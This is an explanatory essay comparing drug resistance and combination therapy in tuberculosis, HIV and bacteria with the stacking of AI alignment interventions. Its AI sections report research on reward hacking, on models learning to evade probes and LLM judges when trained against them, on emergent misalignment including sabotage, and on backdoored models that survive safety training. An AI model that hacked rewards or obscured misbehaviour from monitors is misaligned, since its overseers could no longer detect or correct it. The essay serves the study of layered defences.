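# Combination therapy, collateral sensitivity and the stacking of AI alignment interventions

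## Drug resistance, alignment interventions and the question that joins them

Combination therapy is treatment with two or more drugs together, chosen so that a pathogen resistant to one is still susceptible to the others. Doctors adopted it for tuberculosis around 1950 and for HIV in the mid-1990s because single drugs had worked for a while and then failed. A change that makes a pathogen resistant to one drug sometimes makes it more susceptible to another, an effect called collateral sensitivity.

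AI developers also stack protections. No single technique reliably stops a language model from behaving in ways they do not want, so they combine several and count on one to catch what another misses. How much this improves safety depends on whether the protections fail separately or together, and the value of a second drug depends on much the same thing.

### How a drug selects for resistance

An infection is a population of microbes, usually a very large one. Each time a bacterium divides or a virus copies itself, there is a small chance of a copying error, called a mutation. A few of these mutations alter the part of the microbe that a drug acts on. Without the drug, a microbe with such a mutation has no advantage and may well grow more slowly than the others. Once treatment starts, the susceptible majority dies or stops growing, while the mutant keeps multiplying and passes on the change.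 Eventually, most of the remaining microbes carry the mutation, and the drug no longer works.

Doctors saw this early and clearly in tuberculosis. Streptomycin, which Albert Schatz discovered in 1944, was the first antibiotic to succeed against the disease, and Britain's Medical Research Council tested it in a randomized trial against bed rest, then the standard treatment. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004), written by a physician who worked on the trial, reports that 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died in the first six months, against 15 of 52 on bed rest alone. Over the next six months deaths were nearly equal, with 8 more in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the other. Crofton saw patients improve and then decline as their bacilli became resistant. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg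 and colleagues, 1950) reports that 35 of 41 patients in the trial came to carry strains more than ten times as resistant as a reference strain, usually within two months of starting treatment.

The bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle had meanwhile counted the resistant bacilli in patients' sputum. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports that one patient already had resistant bacilli before the first injection, at a proportion of 1 in 88,750. Five weeks later the proportion was 1 in 367, about 240 times as high.

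Bignall and colleagues thought that if resistant bacilli were at a disadvantage without streptomycin, pauses in treatment might let them die out. They assigned 45 patients to streptomycin in alternate weeks, in alternate months or without a break, and resistance appeared no later in the groups with pauses. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that adding a second drug did reduce resistance. After 120 days, streptomycin resistance was present in 70% of cases on streptomycin alone and in at most 9% when patients also took para-aminosalicylic acid, a synthetic drug that acts on the same bacillus.

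HIV evolves faster still, because the enzyme that copies its genome does not proofread. In an untreated person, the virus infects between a million and a billion cells a day and makes about one error per 100,000 nucleotides (the letters of its genome) copied, according to *HIV evolution and diversity in ART-treated patients* (van Zyl, Bale and Kearney, 2018). At those rates, between 10 and 10,000 newly infected cells each day carry a change at any given position in the genome. A drug that one mutation can defeat therefore fails quickly. The first HIV drugs were often of this sort, and *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) notes that nearly everyone who took them developed resistance within six months, sometimes within weeks. In patients who took nevirapine alone, the amount of virus in the blood returned to its pre-treatment level within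 weeks, according to *The Emerging Profile of Cross-Resistance among the Nonnucleoside HIV-1 Reverse Transcriptase Inhibitors*.

Resistance does not explain every relapse in HIV. When de Jong, Veenstra and colleagues followed 24 people on zidovudine (AZT), the first HIV drug, the virus rebounded between the first and third months, apparently independently of resistance. Their modelling suggests that the drug had briefly allowed the immune cells that HIV infects to recover, giving the virus more cells to infect. It is also hard to tell whether the mutants that take over were present before treatment or arose during it. Van Zyl and colleagues think AZT-resistant mutants were probably present at low levels before treatment, but *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* treats the general question as open.

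### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network processes text in layers, each of which computes numbers called activations, and it uses the last layer's activations to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network on a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the word or fragment that came next.

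In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the AI researcher Florian Mai explain that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining. But they point out that a freshly pretrained model is erratic and poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. The balance may be shifting, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to work done after pretraining.

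Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has no example answer to copy. It produces an output, a program or another model scores that output, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding task, the score may be whether the code passes its tests. For a conversation, it often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained on human judgements of which answers are better. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

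The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can raise its score without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Reward models also have flaws, and a model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model will learn to exploit them. Westover and Khandelwal note in a post they co-wrote for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that developers limit the number of reinforcement learning steps for this reason.

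Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists others that researchers have documented: lying, hiding capabilities, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people in simulated scenarios. It adds that many of the most worrying examples come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave the model conflicting instructions or a chance to evade oversight.

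### Three kinds of alignment intervention

An alignment intervention is anything developers do to a model to prevent, detect or correct behaviour they do not want. It can act on the model's weights, its activations, or its input or output text.

A training intervention changes the model's weights. In refusal training, developers pair requests the model should refuse, such as requests for help making a weapon, with polite refusals, then fine-tune the model on the pairs. They may also reward refusals directly through reinforcement learning. The model generalises imperfectly from these requests to new ones, and users still find jailbreaks, which are rewordings or framings that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

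An interpretability intervention reads or changes a model's activations. The simplest example is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. To build a probe for deception, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers, *h*. They then fit a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive statements and low for the honest ones. The probe flags a new input if this sum exceeds a chosen threshold. This method assumes that deception leaves a consistent trace in the activations, and Dung and Mai name the absence of such a trace as a condition under which methods of this family might fail. Researchers can also change the activations through representation engineering. They find the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept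 such as honesty, and add or subtract it while the model runs.

Behavioural interventions test, classify or filter a model's inputs and outputs without touching its internals. A text classifier, for example, is a separate model that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above some threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The classifier uses only the text it receives, so a harmful request may pass if it is encoded or split into innocuous pieces.

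A monitor is any automatic detector of unwanted behaviour. Probes, text classifiers and LLM judges (language models that assess another model's output) are all monitors. Developers can use a monitor after training to block or report what it flags. They can also use it during training by lowering the model's score whenever the monitor flags something, which makes the monitor part of the signal that shapes the model's weights.

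### What training against a misbehaviour can leave behind

Suppose, for illustration, that a coding model earns 1 point for passing all its tests by a hack and an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt, and that the developers subtract 1 point whenever a monitor detects a hack. A detected hack now earns nothing, so honest attempts score higher and training moves the model towards them. But a hack that the monitor misses still earns the full point. If the model stumbles on one, reinforcement learning will make it more common while the monitor's results keep improving. In this outcome, called obfuscation, the model keeps the unwanted behaviour but changes its outputs or activations so that the monitor no longer detects it.

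This does happen in experiments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that when a model was penalized each time a probe or an LLM judge flagged reward hacking, it consistently learned to reward hack anyway, and to respond in ways that specifically lowered the monitors' accuracy. With the LLM judge, its task performance ended slightly above where it had started, and with probes, slightly below. Reinforcement learning without hacking improved performance far more.

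Developers cannot tell from the monitor's reading which outcome they have. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes runs of one training set-up that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a run. Some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost nothing but hacking, and the monitor gave the same low reading for both.

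Misbehaviour can also survive because the training doesn't cover the situations in which it occurs. The abstract of an Anthropic paper, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, describes a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks and then began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. After RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted outside them. Dung and Mai cite a similar, older result from Hubinger and colleagues, who built a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour) did not remove the misbehaviour, even when combined.

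Penalising the hacks that a monitor recognises lets the others become more common, much as streptomycin clears the bacilli susceptible to it and leaves the resistant ones. An infection and a model in training differ in real ways, not least because a model is a single set of weights rather than a population of competing organisms. Still, the two are similar enough to suggest trying the remedy that worked in medicine, combination therapy.

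### The question in two parts

AI developers already describe their approach to safety in terms that fit combination therapy. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth in their published safety plans. This means using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them, and it is a standard principle in nuclear power and other hazardous industries. But Dung and Mai also point out that every technique has failure modes, conditions under which it has a real chance of failing, and that stacking techniques would add no protection if they all had the same failure modes. To their knowledge, no earlier study had focused on this overlap.

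Researchers can test whether training, interpretability and behavioural interventions fail on different cases by running several of them on the same collection of misbehaviour and measuring the joint failure rate, which is the share of cases where all of them fail. If the failures are independent, this rate should be close to the product of the separate failure rates. A much higher rate means the interventions tend to fail on the same cases.

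The other part of the question is whether escaping one intervention makes it harder or easier for a model to escape another, or makes no difference. The test is to train a model against one monitor until that monitor no longer flags anything, check that the misbehaviour is still there, and then apply a second monitor that was not used in the training. If the second monitor detects less than it did before the training, the result resembles cross-resistance, in which one change protects a pathogen against two or more drugs. If it detects more, the result resembles collateral sensitivity, and developers would have a reason to choose their monitors in pairs.

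Answering one part of the question does not answer the other. Two monitors might miss quite different cases in an ordinary test, but a few thousand steps of training a model against the first could still produce misbehaviour that neither detects.

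## Why a pathogen rarely escapes several drugs at once

Adding para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS) to streptomycin made streptomycin resistance much rarer in tuberculosis. The usual explanation is that very few bacilli carry mutations that make them resistant to both drugs. A pathogen needs three mutations to resist three drugs, which is rarer still.

When a pathogen resists one drug in a combination, the others still slow its growth and shrink the population in which new mutants arise. For HIV, this suppression may matter more than the need for several mutations.

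### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose a pathogen makes *N* copies of itself in a day, and each copy has a probability *u*₁ of carrying a mutation that makes it resistant to the first drug. On average, *N* × *u*₁ of the day's copies will resist that drug. If a different mutation, with probability *u*₂, gives resistance to the second drug, and the two mutations occur independently, the expected number of copies that resist both drugs is *N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂. For three drugs it is *N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × *u*₃.

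When this expected number, *m*, is well below 1, it nearly equals the probability that at least one such copy exists. For larger values, the probability is 1 − e^(−*m*) if the mutants arise independently.

*HIV-1 dynamics in vivo* (Perelson, Neumann and colleagues, 1996) estimated *N* for HIV from the fall in five patients' viral load after they took a drug that stops new virus particles from maturing. Before treatment, these patients produced about 10 billion particles a day. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) put the mutation rate at 3 per 100,000 sites copied. Multiplying the two gives about 300,000 particles a day with a mutation at any one site. About 9 a day would have mutations at two given sites, and about 0.0003 a day, or one every ten years, would have mutations at three.

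*N* should probably be the number of cells infected each day rather than the number of virions, because HIV makes these errors when it copies its RNA into DNA inside a newly infected cell, and most virions never infect a cell. Perelson and Ribeiro give a figure of about 100 million cells a day, while *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2018) gives about a billion.

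| What is counted | Number a day | Mutation at one given site | At two | At three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virions (Perelson and colleagues) | 10 billion | 300,000 | 9 | 0.0003 |
| Infected cells (Hill and colleagues) | 1 billion | 30,000 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| Infected cells (Perelson and Ribeiro) | 100 million | 3,000 | 0.09 | 0.000003 |

By the lowest of the three counts, a particular double mutant appears about every eleven days and a particular triple mutant about once in a thousand years. By all three, if each drug takes only one mutation to defeat, two drugs are a weak barrier and three are a strong one.

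The mutation rate is uncertain. Van Zyl and colleagues use 1 error per 100,000 sites, which would make triple mutants 27 times rarer than in the table. The table's higher rate also includes every kind of error at a site, whereas resistance usually requires one particular substitution. But several different mutations can often defeat the same drug. In *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, Pleuni Pennings assumes five main resistance mutations for a given drug combination, with a total rate of 5 in 100,000. These corrections are small compared with the factor of roughly 30,000 that a third drug adds.

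### Mutants that build up before treatment

The daily figures count only viruses that acquire all their mutations in a single round of copying. They leave out a more important possibility, that a virus inherits one mutation from its parent and adds another. Some resistant viruses may therefore already exist when treatment starts.

How common resistant mutants are depends on how much the mutation reduces the virus's fitness when there is no drug. If copying creates mutants at rate *u* and competition removes a fraction *s* of them in each generation, the two processes balance when mutants make up a share *u*/*s* of the population. With Pennings's values, *u* = 0.00005 and *s* = 0.05, that share is 1 in 1,000. If each further mutation multiplies the share by the same factor, double mutants make up 1 in a million and triple mutants 1 in a billion. The simulations in *Optimal Timing and Duration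 of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* produced the same frequencies for the first months of infection under deliberately cautious assumptions. Viruses with four mutations were generally absent, as were viruses with three under less cautious assumptions.

A frequency of 1 in a billion is tens of thousands of times higher than the chance of three mutations in one round of copying. At that frequency, a patient with a large viral population could plausibly carry a triple mutant. Whether three drugs are enough therefore depends partly on how much resistance mutations weaken the virus before treatment.

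The chance of escape also depends on the size of the pathogen population. In *Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy*, Luo, Piovoso and colleagues (2011) estimate the chance that a patient already carries virus resistant to a new regimen as 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of resistant viruses. If resistance requires two mutations, the chance is 64% for a patient with 30,000 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood and 7% for one with 2,000. If it requires three, they consider existing resistance very unlikely at any usual viral load. The 64% estimate corresponds to an *m* of about 1, so requiring a third mutation that occurs at a rate of 3 in 100,000 would lower the chance to about 1 in 30,000. Luo and colleagues add that the virus could reach full resistance through partly resistant strains nobody has identified, which would make resistance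 more likely than the number of mutations suggests.

### The same calculation for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis bacilli mutate much more slowly than HIV. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* reports that resistance mutations arise at a rate of 48 per billion cell divisions for isoniazid and 3.2 per billion for rifampicin, the two main drugs. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) gives a range of 100 million to 10 billion bacilli in the lungs by the time a patient has symptoms.

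If *N* is 1 billion, the calculation gives 48 bacilli resistant to isoniazid, about 3 resistant to rifampicin and 0.00000015 resistant to both, so about 1 patient in 6.5 million would carry a doubly resistant bacillus before treatment. Colijn and colleagues report that earlier researchers had reached a similar figure, about 1 in 10 million, and had concluded that resistance to both drugs must result from poor treatment.

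Colijn and colleagues argue that this calculation is badly wrong. First, a bacillus can acquire the two mutations in separate divisions. If a mutation that confers resistance to isoniazid occurs early, while the infection is still growing, the mutant leaves thousands of descendants, and any of them can acquire the second mutation. Second, the immune system kills many bacilli as the infection grows, so reaching a billion living bacilli takes many more than a billion divisions, and a mutation can occur in each one.

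In Colijn and colleagues' model, an infection begins with one susceptible bacillus and grows until the patient has symptoms. By then it contains an average of about 5,000 isoniazid-resistant bacilli, although the number varies enormously between patients. They use a rifampicin mutation rate of 3.3 in a billion, so one further division by each of these bacilli would give about a 1 in 60,000 chance of double resistance. The model also includes the divisions of resistant bacilli that have since died, which raises the chance to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 20,000. Some doubly resistant bacilli die before they can multiply, which lowers the risk about tenfold but still leaves it far above 1 in 10 million.

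Marjorie Pyle counted resistant bacilli directly, which avoids the problem of counting divisions. In one of her patients, 1 bacillus in 88,750 resisted streptomycin before treatment. If resistance to PAS was equally rare and independent, about 1 bacillus in 8 billion would have resisted both drugs. An infection with 10 billion bacilli would contain about one such bacillus, and a smaller infection would probably contain none. This is consistent with the combined treatment preventing resistance in most patients but not all.

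Multiplying the frequencies of resistance to isoniazid, rifampicin, ethambutol and pyrazinamide gives a theoretical frequency of about 10⁻²⁵ for bacilli resistant to all four, according to *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* (Nguyen, Contamin and colleagues, 2018). The paper contrasts this with a clinical study by Gao and colleagues, who followed 1,671 infections that were susceptible to all the drugs tested at the start of standard treatment. Sixty-two acquired resistance: 29 to one drug, 13 to two, 14 to three and 6 to four. Independent mutations in a single division cannot explain the 20 cases of resistance to three or more drugs. Resistance to several drugs must usually build up in steps, so partly resistant bacilli must survive long enough to acquire further resistance.

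### How the other drugs hold back a partly resistant virus

Whether a partly resistant pathogen survives depends on how fast it can still multiply. For HIV, researchers describe this with the reproductive number, the average number of new cells infected by virus from one infected cell. The infection grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In an untreated patient it is about 8, according to Perelson and Ribeiro, though Hill and colleagues report estimates from 2 to 25. At 8, treatment has to block more than seven of every eight new cell infections to bring the number below 1.

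As Feder and colleagues explain, the reasoning behind triple therapy was that each drug could bring the reproductive number below 1 by itself. A virus that became resistant to one drug would still face two others, either of which could make it die out, so it would have little chance to acquire the next mutation.

Suppose a virus has a reproductive number of 8 without treatment, each of three drugs blocks 90% of infections, and the drugs' effects multiply. With all three drugs, the reproductive number of susceptible virus falls to 8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.008. For a mutant that completely resists one drug, it falls to 0.08. Both numbers are well below 1, so both viruses disappear quickly.

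Now suppose that each drug blocks only 60% of infections. Susceptible virus on three drugs has a reproductive number of 0.51, so the viral load falls and the treatment appears to work. A mutant that resists one drug has a reproductive number of 1.28, so it can grow even though the other two drugs still work against it. It grows slowly, though, compared with how it would grow if the patient were taking only the drug it resists, when its reproductive number would be the full 8.

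Real drugs don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Hill and colleagues describe experiments in which some pairs of HIV drugs blocked much more infection than expected and others much less. But the example shows that extra drugs can help even when a single mutation is enough for treatment to fail. They slow the mutant's growth and reduce the number of infected cells, so fewer new mutants arise.

### Pennings's argument that suppression matters more

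Pennings thinks this second case describes the triple therapy of the 1990s and early 2000s better than the first. Patients whose treatment failed through resistance usually did not carry virus resistant to all three drugs, as most would have if the virus had needed three mutations to escape. In a British cohort of 4,306 people who started treatment between 1996 and 2003, 13% had resistant virus after two years. The virus resisted one class of drug in 7% of the cohort and more than one class in 6%, including only 1% with resistance to three classes.

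Feder and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a clinical trial of lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Of 327 participants, 79 developed resistance within two years. The virus resisted one drug in 35 of them, two drugs in 36 and all three in 8.

Pennings concludes that one mutation could often raise the reproductive number above 1 despite the other two drugs. On this view, the extra drugs help mainly by shrinking the viral population and weakening the mutant. She built a model to see whether these effects were large enough to explain how rarely resistance appeared.

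The model uses the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random genetic change as the real one. It is far smaller than the number of virions, most of which leave no descendants. Pennings sets it at 2,000 in an untreated patient. Since 1 virus in 1,000 carries a resistance mutation before treatment, this population contains 2 resistant viruses on average.

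Pennings estimates that on triple therapy each resistant virus leaves an average of 1.017 descendants per generation. With such a small advantage, most mutants die out by chance. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the probability that a mutant's line survives is about twice the excess over 1, or 3.4% here. Two mutants present at the start of treatment therefore give roughly a 7% chance that resistance takes hold. In the patient data, resistance appeared in 9.5% of patients in the first year of treatment but in only 3.7% per year after that. Pennings attributes the difference to mutants that were already there, and so puts the chance that they cause resistance at about 6%.

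The 3.7% yearly chance of resistance comes from new mutants. Pennings estimates that treatment reduces the effective population size 18-fold, to 108. At 200 viral generations a year and 5 mutations per 100,000 copies, that population produces about one resistant mutant a year, each with a 3.4% chance of taking hold. If the population had stayed at 2,000, it would have produced about 20 resistant mutants a year, raising the yearly chance of resistance to nearly 50%.

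The match with the patient data does not confirm the model, because Pennings chose the mutant's growth rate and the treated population size to fit those data. The 18-fold reduction also depends heavily on the assumption that resistance mutations lower the virus's fitness by 5%. It would be 37-fold if they lowered it by 10%, and 4-fold if they lowered it by 1%. Still, the model shows that the need for several mutations is not the only possible explanation for the success of triple therapy.

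Better evidence comes from women who took nevirapine during labour to protect their babies from infection. A single dose lasts only a few days, too short for many new mutations to arise, so almost all the resistance it selects must come from resistant virus that was already present. Pennings pooled 23 studies that tested for nevirapine resistance six to eight weeks later. Some of the women had also taken zidovudine during pregnancy, two other drugs during and after labour, or both.

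| Treatment | Women tested | Share with nevirapine-resistant virus |
|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine alone | 952 | 39% |
| Zidovudine beforehand, then nevirapine | 888 | 22% |
| Nevirapine with two further drugs | 372 | 7.8% |
| Zidovudine beforehand, then nevirapine with two further drugs | 292 | 0% |

One mutation is enough for nevirapine resistance in all four groups, so the need for several mutations cannot explain the differences. Pennings estimates that zidovudine roughly halved the effective population size before the women took nevirapine, leaving fewer resistant viruses to select. The two further drugs had a larger effect in her model, reducing a nevirapine-resistant virus's average descendants per generation from 1.54 to 1.025.

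These figures come from separate studies, not from one randomized trial, and the women in them may have differed in other ways. The zero is especially doubtful because most of the women in that group came from a single study whose participants had unusually low viral loads, and because Pennings's model predicts 4%. Still, the difference between 39% and 7.8% is large and in the direction expected from suppression.

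The case for long-term triple therapy is weaker, because a virus with one mutation could also grow if it were sometimes exposed to only one of the drugs. Feder and colleagues consider this explanation, in which drug levels vary over time or between tissues. Triple therapy could then work much as intended wherever all three drugs were present.

Pennings's conclusion may also be specific to the drugs of that period. She notes that resistance became very rare with boosted protease inhibitors, which doctors combine with another drug that raises their concentration. She suggests these drugs may be strong enough to keep the reproductive number of a virus with any single mutation below 1. If so, the virus needs several mutations to escape, and the original argument still applies.

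### How many drugs are enough

The number of drugs in standard treatment has changed as the drugs have improved. Three drugs became the norm for HIV after the trials of 1996 and 1997. Mesplède and Wainberg (2014), in *Is Resistance to Dolutegravir Possible*, report that treatment has since come to suppress the virus in over 90% of patients. They attribute this progress to simpler dosing, milder side effects and more potent drugs, so it is not due only to the number of drugs.

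Dolutegravir blocks the enzyme that inserts HIV's DNA into the genome of an infected cell. In its trials as a first treatment, about 88% of patients reached an undetectable viral load. In the 10% to 15% who had detectable virus, perhaps because they had missed doses, the virus had no resistance mutations to dolutegravir or the drugs they took with it. Some patients whose treatment failed on the comparison regimens did develop resistance.

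Mesplède and Wainberg think HIV can't easily become resistant to dolutegravir without losing much of its ability to replicate. In cell culture, the drug selects for the mutation R263K, which gives slight resistance and slows the virus's replication. A second mutation adds a little more resistance but often reduces replication by over 80%. With older drugs of the same class, a second mutation typically restored replication, but no mutation did so in more than four years of culture with dolutegravir.

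About a year after dolutegravir was approved in the United States, Mesplède and Wainberg warned that wider use would bring more missed doses and test the drug harder. Treatment with just dolutegravir and lamivudine has since become a standard option for HIV. Three drugs are therefore not biologically necessary, since two can be enough if it is very hard for the virus to evolve resistance to one of them.

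*Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* reports that tuberculosis bacilli become resistant to the drug cycloserine about once in 100 billion divisions. By simple multiplication, a population of a billion would contain about 0.01 resistant bacilli, compared with 48 for isoniazid. One possible reason is that cycloserine attacks two enzymes the bacillus cannot live without, so it works like a combination of drugs. Another is that very few mutations can make the bacillus resistant to it.

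*Negligible risk of inducing resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with single-dose rifampicin* describes the standard course for drug-susceptible tuberculosis as four drugs for two months, then two drugs for four months. By the multiplication argument, it makes sense to start with more drugs because the number of bacilli, and so the expected number of resistant ones, is highest at the start. Later there are fewer bacilli left to mutate. But Colijn and colleagues warn that if the surviving bacilli already resist isoniazid or rifampicin, the two drugs that remain, the last four months amount to treatment with a single drug.

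According to Nguyen and colleagues, this four-drug treatment dates from the early 1970s and cured more than 98% of patients in clinical trials. In routine use worldwide, the success rate for new patients was 83%. Resistance explains only part of that gap, because trial patients also have closer supervision and a more reliable drug supply.

### What the result depends on

The multiplication argument and the suppression argument both require every drug to work by itself. The original case for triple therapy was that any one of the drugs would bring the reproductive number below 1. If one of three drugs has little effect, or the infection already resists it when treatment starts, the patient is effectively taking two.

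All the drugs must also be present wherever the pathogen is, for as long as treatment lasts. In a part of the lung that only isoniazid reaches, a bacillus can survive with resistance to isoniazid alone, even if the patient has taken other drugs.

Finally, resistance to each drug must require a separate mutation. *Triple Combination Antiviral Drug (TCAD) Composed of Amantadine, Oseltamivir, and Ribavirin* states this premise in a similar calculation for influenza: each drug acts on a different target, and resistance to each takes one change in the genome. If a single mutation defeated two drugs, the expected number of viruses resistant to both would be *N* × *u* instead of *N* × *u* × *u*. With 100 million infected cells a day, that would be 3,000 viruses instead of 0.09.

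A single mutation can protect HIV against several drugs in the same class. Luo and colleagues give the example of 103N, which protects the virus against the whole class of drugs that includes nevirapine. A patient who took two drugs from that class would get little benefit from the second. Doctors can largely avoid this problem by combining drugs from different classes, since, as Feder and colleagues note, HIV's mutations do not protect it across several classes.

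In cancer treatment, the evolving population is tumour cells, and doctors have often had to assume that resistance to one drug does not bring resistance to another. Palmer, Chidley and Sorger tested this assumption in 2019 for R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment for lymphoma, and found low cross-resistance among its drugs.

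## How drug combinations fail

Drug combinations depend on conditions that often do not hold. One mutation can protect bacteria against several unrelated drugs, and a drug may reach parts of the body that its partners do not. Bacteria can also survive a drug without being resistant to it, and some drugs interact in ways that give resistant pathogens a greater advantage.

### Cross-resistance through pumps

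Combining drugs from different classes is a less reliable way to avoid cross-resistance in bacteria than in HIV. Many bacteria have pumps in their membranes that expel foreign compounds, and one type of pump can expel drugs that attack different parts of the cell. A regulatory protein normally keeps the number of pumps low. If a mutation disables that protein, the cell makes more pumps, which lower the concentration inside the cell of every drug they expel.

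In *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution to Drug Pairs* (2021), Jahn, Simon and colleagues exposed the gut bacterium *E. coli* to 22 single antibiotics and 33 pairs. They grew eight populations under each treatment for 18 days, raising the dose from a quarter of the concentration that cuts growth by 90% to more than ten times that concentration.

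They then sequenced 313 isolates that had become resistant. *marR* had mutated most often, with 101 mutations in the gene itself and 15 in the DNA that controls it. It codes for a regulator of at least 80 other genes, including some that produce pumps. Bacteria that evolved under tetracyclines, which block protein production, often had mutations similar to those in bacteria that evolved under beta-lactams, which attack the cell wall.

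Most pairs still limited resistance. For 32 of them, Jahn and colleagues compared the resistance that evolved under the pair with the resistance that evolved under each drug alone. A score of 1 meant the pair made no difference, and lower scores meant less resistance. The median score was below 1 for every pair except ciprofloxacin with azithromycin, and below 0.5 for 28 pairs. The median was 0.36 where resistance to one drug tended to bring resistance to the other, and 0.23 where it had no such effect, but the strength of the cross-resistance hardly correlated with the score. The mutations involved were a better guide, and pairs worked especially well when bacteria needed different mutations from those that defeat either drug alone.

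Cross-resistance also affects bedaquiline and clofazimine, two drugs that doctors use when tuberculosis resists the standard treatment. Bedaquiline blocks the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy in the cell. Clofazimine works differently, but the same pump can expel both drugs from the bacterium. The gene *Rv0678* codes for the protein that limits production of this pump. In 2014, Andries and colleagues showed that mutations in this gene make both drugs less effective, and they found such mutations in bacilli from patients who had taken bedaquiline.

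These mutations usually raise the minimal inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest drug concentration that stops a microbe from growing, only a few-fold. But many different mutations have this effect, because almost any change that disables the regulator increases the number of pumps. Far fewer mutations can protect bedaquiline's target, since the enzyme must still make ATP. A patient who has taken clofazimine may therefore carry bacilli that are already less susceptible to bedaquiline. Giving the two drugs together also protects less against resistance than their different targets would suggest.

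### Gaining resistance one drug at a time

Even when resistance to each drug requires a separate mutation, a pathogen can acquire the mutations one at a time if it sometimes meets only one of the drugs. Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy and rapid evolution of multidrug resistance*, modelled how this could happen in a patient with HIV who takes two drugs. In their model, both drugs reach most of the body, but neither reaches a small sanctuary where susceptible virus keeps growing. The model can also include a region that only one drug reaches.

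Without a one-drug region, the virus has to acquire both mutations in the sanctuary before it can spread. Mutants that resist one drug keep arising there, but they grow more slowly than susceptible virus and are repeatedly outcompeted to extinction. They can't grow in the rest of the body either, because the other drug stops them. In a one-drug region, they can multiply without competition. Their descendants then need only one more mutation to spread through the rest of the body.

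The one-drug region can be very small and still matter. As in the earlier calculation for untreated patients, single mutants make up about *u*/*s* of the virus in the sanctuary and double mutants about (*u*/*s*)², where *u* is the mutation rate and *s* the fitness cost. The number of viruses that migrate to a region is proportional to its size. If one drug reaches *N*₁ cells and both drugs reach *N*₂ cells, the two routes to full resistance compare as follows:

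- Double mutants move directly into the region with both drugs at a rate proportional to (*u*/*s*)² × *N*₂.
- Single mutants move into the one-drug region at a rate proportional to (*u*/*s*) × *N*₁.

Once a single mutant has settled in the one-drug region, the second mutation follows comparatively quickly. Over a long treatment, the stepwise route is therefore more common if *N*₁/*N*₂ is greater than *u*/*s*. With a mutation rate (*u*) of 1 in 100,000 and a fitness cost (*s*) of 5%, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. If both drugs reach 10 million cells (*N*₂), the stepwise route is more common when the one-drug region (*N*₁) has more than 2,000 cells.

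The model also predicts that the drug with the widest reach will usually fail first, because it is most often the only drug present. If one drug is alone in a region twice as large as the region where the other is alone, resistance to it should come first about twice as often. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues suggest that this could explain why bacteria often become resistant to rifampicin, which penetrates tissue well, when doctors pair it with vancomycin, which does not.

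Doctors sometimes choose such a pair to treat as much of the body as possible. In the model, this helps if it eliminates the sanctuary, since no susceptible virus is left to produce new mutants. If it only shrinks the sanctuary, it can speed up resistance, which evolves fastest when the sanctuary and the one-drug region are about the same size. The model assumes that each drug either works fully in a region or is absent from it, whereas real concentrations vary more gradually.

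### The order in which HIV drugs fail

If unequal coverage causes resistance to triple therapy, the same drug should fail first in most patients who take a given combination. Feder and colleagues found that it does. In the trial of lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir, 35 patients had virus that resisted a single drug, and in all of them that drug was lamivudine. Another 36 had virus that resisted two drugs, and in 35 of them those drugs were lamivudine and nelfinavir.

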